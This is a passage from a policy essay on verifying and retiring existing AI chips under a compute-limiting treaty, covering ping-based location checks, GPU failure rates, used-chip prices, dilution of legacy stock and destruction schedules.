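One method in the bill uses a ping to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports a demonstration of this kind of check on H100s, so it can work on chips that companies already own. But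 the check proves only the location of whoever holds the chip's private key, and a state that extracted the key could answer from anywhere. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to attackers of that strength as an open challenge.

Industry statements about whether the requirements are feasible have been mixed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's representatives did not put this in writing.

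Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill that month.

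*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would cover existing chips only in part. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on data-centre chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would fall under the rule only if it were re-exported or transferred. The department could also verify and record who owns exported chips and where they are, which seems to include chips sold earlier. The amendment exempts all chips in the United States, where Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up.

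Companies could meet the requirement without pings, through periodic inspections or, if they are reliable American operators, statements that all their chips are accounted for. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not mean random, so an owner with advance notice could move chips before or after a visit. The amendment explicitly does not require a kill switch or, for location checks, physical changes to hardware. If Congress passed this text, the resulting register could help inspectors compile a baseline declaration for chips outside the United States, but it would not show what those chips were computing.

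### How much inspectors could verify today

Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some agreements on existing hardware. Their example is an agreement to pool resources, in which the partners work on a shared project and can see much of what the others contribute. A training limit is harder to verify because inspectors have to establish that nobody used the chips for anything other than permitted work. Harack and colleagues agree that states cannot yet do this, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress.

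Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but engineers have not yet built many of these solutions or had skilled attackers try to defeat them. Their two types of external monitoring also share a weakness because both need sealed computers that neither state can subvert. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but argue that broad physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

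Until the retrofits are ready, how much inspectors can verify through access depends on the limit. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed it, and visiting inspectors could see whether its owner had added chips or linked it to other sites. The same cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. If an agreement with that lower limit took effect before the retrofits were ready, inspectors would have to split the cluster into very small groups of chips, cut its power or accept that they could not tell whether its owner was complying.

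## How long existing chips last and how they could be retired

Old chips break down, and their owners replace them with faster ones, so the problem of legacy chips might shrink even without action by inspectors. Companies usually stop using a chip before it fails, when a newer one would earn more in the same rack. A state running a secret project does not have to make a profit, so it can use its chips until they break, and the problem would shrink more slowly.

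### How often chips fail

The largest public record of failures covers the GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) reduced the record to 19,319 usable cases and looked for each GPU's first failure. In 1,127 cases the computer lost contact with the GPU, and in 3,093 the GPU had a memory error that it could detect but not correct. The other 78 per cent had neither failure.

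If every GPU had run for seven years, those figures would imply a failure rate of about 3.5 per cent a year. But Titan held only 18,688 GPUs at a time and used more than 30,000 in total, so many ran for less than seven years. If they ran for four years on average, the rate was about 6 per cent a year.

The economic model *GATE* (2025) uses a far higher rate, 30 per cent a year, also derived from Titan. It cites an average of about 2.8 years before a GPU failed. The two rates agree only if the average GPU in the cleaned record ran for about ten months, which is hard to believe because Titan operated for nearly seven years. The 2.8 years may be an average for only the GPUs that failed, which would leave out the majority that did not.

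Titan's GPUs may also be a poor guide to newer chips. Memory errors made up nearly three-quarters of the first failures on Titan. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a system that includes Nvidia's A100 and H100, and found that GPU memory ran more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU. Many of the errors on Delta interrupt a job without destroying the chip. The paper estimates that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with these errors, so a hidden project that wanted 10,000 chips running would need 500 to 2,000 spares.

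Owners can also affect how long their chips last. GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets failed sooner than those at the bottom, probably because the air there was hotter. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) also modelled how a GPU's position affects its chance of failing. A state with a fixed stock could make it last longer by cooling its chips well and using parts from broken cards to repair others.

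How long operators use their chips suggests that most last for many years. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), supercomputers typically stay in service for five to seven years, although the average system remains on the Top500 list of the world's fastest for only 1.4 years. The operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay keep its GPUs busy 85 to 94 per cent of the time for five or six years, then use them for lighter work for several more. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) therefore spreads the emissions from making the GPUs over ten years.

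A failure rate of 5 per cent a year is consistent with this evidence, though nobody has published a measured lifetime for H100s because the chips are too new. At that rate, 77 per cent of chips would still work after five years and 60 per cent after ten. At GATE's rate of 30 per cent a year, only 17 per cent would still work after five years.

### When chips stop paying their way

Companies commonly spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years in their accounts. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025) that this is too long, because a chip may be competitive at the frontier for only one or two years. Nvidia responds that buyers put older chips to less demanding uses, such as running finished models. Kshirsagar doubts there are enough of these buyers, because anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power,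 cooling and skilled staff, and the companies with those resources are mostly the ones that have old chips to sell.

Rental prices support part of this argument. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent at the peak and about $2.10 in December 2025, when an A100 cost $1.35. Kshirsagar concludes that owners were recovering little more than their running costs. But electricity is only a small part of those costs. An H100 and its share of the server use about a kilowatt, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about a twentieth of the rent. An owner would therefore have reason to switch off a working H100 mainly where power was scarce and a newer chip could earn more from the same supply.

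*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) is more optimistic about the investment. It estimates that a new data centre's revenues and profits typically exceed its initial cost after a few quarters, and it expects owners to move older chips to easier tasks.

A government that could not buy replacements for the chips in a secret project would keep running them long after a cloud company would have sold them. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 10,000 hidden H100s would cost about $9 million a year, while buying the same number new would cost around $300 million.

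Falling prices also make it easier to assemble a hidden stock. According to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), operators replace many data-centre GPUs about every three years, which puts millions of used ones on the market each time. By March 2026, eBay sellers were asking $60 for an Nvidia V100 (released in 2018), 99.4 per cent below its original price, and $1,900 for an A100 (2020), 84.2 per cent below. *DumpsterCluster* describes running a language model with 70 billion weights on such cards.

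An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, by the conversion in Epoch AI's sales data. Used A100s therefore cost about $6,000 per H100-equivalent, around a quarter of the price of a new H100. They use about 1.8 times as much electricity as H100s for the same work, which would make a large site easier to notice but would matter little at a small one.

Cheap used chips also weaken the assumption in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty that few hobbyists would exceed its monitoring threshold, which is the speed or memory of 16 H100s. Eighty V100s with 16 gigabytes each have the same total memory as 16 H100s, and at $60 each they cost $4,800. They pose little danger, because they would need six or seven years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But the rule would cover more hobbyists and small laboratories than its drafters expected, and more every year as prices fell.

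Companies ordinarily retire chips by selling them, often to smaller owners who keep worse records. The chips stay in circulation, and each sale is a chance for a chip to disappear from the registry.

### How new chips dilute old ones

Even if old chips keep working, they will make up a smaller share of the total as factories produce more. How fast their share shrinks depends on how fast the whole stock grows, but the best-known recent estimate covers only new sales. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. The growth in 2023 was about sixfold.

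The total stock is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a more direct measure in November, reporting that capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so growth may be slowing, in which case existing chips' share of the total would also shrink more slowly.

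If total capacity doubles every nine months and no old chips fail, their share of it is

share of old chips = 1 ÷ 2^(months since the agreement ÷ 9)

The table compares this with three cases in which either an agreement restricts production or sales stop growing. It assumes that 5 per cent of chips fail each year, except in the first two rows, which leave out failures. Including them would lower those shares slightly.

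| Production after the agreement starts | Old chips' share after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity doubles every nine months | 40% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| Factories keep selling at last year's rate | 62% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Factories only replace chips that fail | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| Factories stop making AI chips | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Old chips that still work, in every case** | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |

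The bottom row matters most for a fixed limit on training. Suppose a state hides 50,000 H100s when an agreement begins that limits training to 10^27 FLOP. After five years about 38,700 would still work, and they could reach the limit in less than ten months. The stock would take about nine years to shrink to 31,700, the number of chips that would need a full year to reach the limit. At GATE's failure rate, it would shrink that far in about 15 months. The dispute over failure rates therefore matters when a hidden stock is only slightly larger than the limit requires. It hardly matters for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because even at GATE's higher rate the stock would take 14 years to become too small to reach that limit within a year.

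All these figures assume that training methods do not improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a stock that lost 5 per cent of its chips in a year would still become 5.7 times as useful.

A treaty to halt AI development would probably restrict chip production, which would slow or stop dilution. Scher and colleagues would let an executive council, initially the United States and China, cap yearly output at a level that lets owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. This is closest to the third row. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, they suggest banning new AI chips altogether. The world's only AI chips would then be old ones, including any that inspectors had missed.

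Chip failures can make verification harder. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, about a million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's count would break annually. If owners scrapped one in ten of those without a certificate, the number unaccounted for would grow by about 100,000 a year, even if nobody was hiding anything.

### Whether governing new chips is enough

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) accepts that old chips will run for years without governance hardware and calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". Gomes argues that governments need only control the new chips entering the market. If outsiders can verify what every new AI chip has been doing, the share of chips they cannot verify will fall as new ones spread. Export controls, supply-chain tracking and inspections would deal with smuggling in the meantime.

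Gomes cites two precedents: the phase-out of leaded petrol and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Both set stricter standards for new production and allowed a transition of several years. Neither had to eliminate every old source at once to work.

Those phase-outs differ from a training limit in how harm depends on the amount of equipment left. Each old refrigerator that leaks chlorofluorocarbons does a small amount of damage, so halving the number of refrigerators roughly halves the damage they do. Halving a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s only lengthens a training run of 10^26 FLOP from 12 days to 23, and the delay does not halve any danger from the resulting model.

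Old equipment also depended on the restricted substances. Leaking refrigerators had to be refilled and cars had to be refuelled, so limits on producing those substances eventually affected existing machines too. Old chips need only electricity, so limits on producing new chips would not stop them from running.

If growth continues, Gomes is right about the share, since chips made before the agreement would fall to 6 per cent of capacity in three years. That would be enough for a treaty concerned only with the frontier. It would also be enough for the rules Gomes proposes, which would require large training runs to be recorded and chips to check in regularly but would not restrict what anyone trains. For those rules, the share of computing that authorities can see is a sensible measure of progress.

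Even then, dilution could start only when factories began fitting the new hardware. If that took two years and capacity kept doubling every nine months, the stock of chips without the hardware would first grow more than sixfold. A government negotiating such a treaty would have reason to insist on the hardware early, even in a crude form.

If the agreement stops production, Gomes's argument fails because there would be no new chips to govern. If it allows only replacement, three-quarters of the stock would still be old chips after five years. Gomes does not discuss either case. A state that wanted to hold capability fixed would have to find, refit or retire the old chips, even if production continued.

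### What a retirement schedule would need

Scher and colleagues consider destroying all existing chips but decide against it. Destruction would delay any state that broke the agreement, because it would first have to make new chips, which is slow and conspicuous. But owners would also lose the benefits of running current AI models, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring makes that sacrifice unnecessary. They hope that once governments were tracking the old chips, engineers could refit them within one or two years.

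Owners would still have to retire some chips, because some will always be broken and some types may be too old to refit. A schedule would first have to set the order in which chips are retired. The figures below, calculated from Epoch AI's January 2026 data, cover recorded sales to the end of 2024.

| Chip type | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Chips to destroy for each H100-equivalent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
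| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400,000 | 140,000 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 million | 320,000 | 3.2 |
| Google TPU v5e | 2.3 million | 450,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia H20 | 960,000 | 140,000 | 6.7 |

Retiring the oldest chips first would cost owners least but remove little computing power. Destroying every A100, A800 and TPU v5e in the table would require about 3.3 million certificates and remove 770,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Koopmanschap and Barten's total. Starting with the H100s would remove far more computing power per chip, but owners would resist more. A better criterion may be whether inspectors can monitor a chip. The oldest types generally have the weakest security features, so a schedule could retire them first and give owners of H100s a deadline for refitting.

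The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for cutting existing stocks, listed the ships to scrap by name. Chips are too numerous and too alike to list that way, so a schedule for retiring them would have to identify them by type and serial number.

Each chip would then have to be verifiably destroyed. Scher and colleagues would forbid owners to destroy chips without oversight, or to salvage or sell parts without permission. An international technical body would approve the destruction methods and receive a certificate for each chip. The proposal leaves the details to an annex. Inspectors would at least have to check that each card matched its registry entry, because an owner could otherwise relabel a $60 V100 as an H100 and hand it over. The ban on salvage matters because a card with a failed processor may still carry working high-bandwidth memory.

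The work would be repetitive but manageable. Destroying the 3.6 million H100s and H200s over five years would mean about 2,900 every working day.

Scher and colleagues also propose monitoring the repair trade and having governments buy broken chips. The price would have to be higher than a repair shop's offer, so that owners don't sell to the shop, but lower than the price of a working chip, so that owners have no reason to break theirs.

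Compensation for working chips would be more expensive. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for fair compensation. Governments and owners could disagree widely about what is fair. An A100 bought in 2020 may be worth nothing in its owner's accounts, but buyers were paying around $1,900 for one in 2026. At that price, all the A100s and A800s in the table would cost about $1.9 billion. The H100s and H200s cost around $90 billion when new, at the $25,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes. The agreement itself would also lower the chips' value by barring their use in large training runs, and owners would presumably ask for the price from before the agreement.

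None of the three proposals that discuss the future of old chips in most detail contains a complete schedule.

| Element | Scher and colleagues | Aarne and Petrie | Gomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order by chip type | None; they rank clusters by size for registration | None | None |
| Verified destruction | Certificates for all discarded chips | A trusted facility, for failed chips with guarantee processors | None |
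| Purchase of broken chips | Yes | None | None |
| Compensation | Purchases, subsidised storage and eminent domain | None | None |
| Date for retiring old chips | None | None | None |

The destruction rule that Aarne and Petrie suggest covers only the new devices they propose, not the chips that inspectors would find hardest to monitor. Scher and colleagues' draft sets deadlines only for registering and consolidating clusters, so an owner could meet all of them and keep every chip indefinitely. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, set staged deadlines for destruction, although the largest holders missed them.

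Negotiators would also have to decide how many chips to destroy before the search for hidden ones was complete. If a state hid 50,000 H100s, they would make up about 0.25 per cent of Koopmanschap and Barten's total. If every state then destroyed 90 per cent of its declared chips, the hidden chips' share would rise to 2.4 per cent, and the rest of the world would have a tenth of its former computing power for building defences. States would therefore have reason to retire working chips slowly at first, in matching stages, and to speed up only as they became more confident in each other's declarations.
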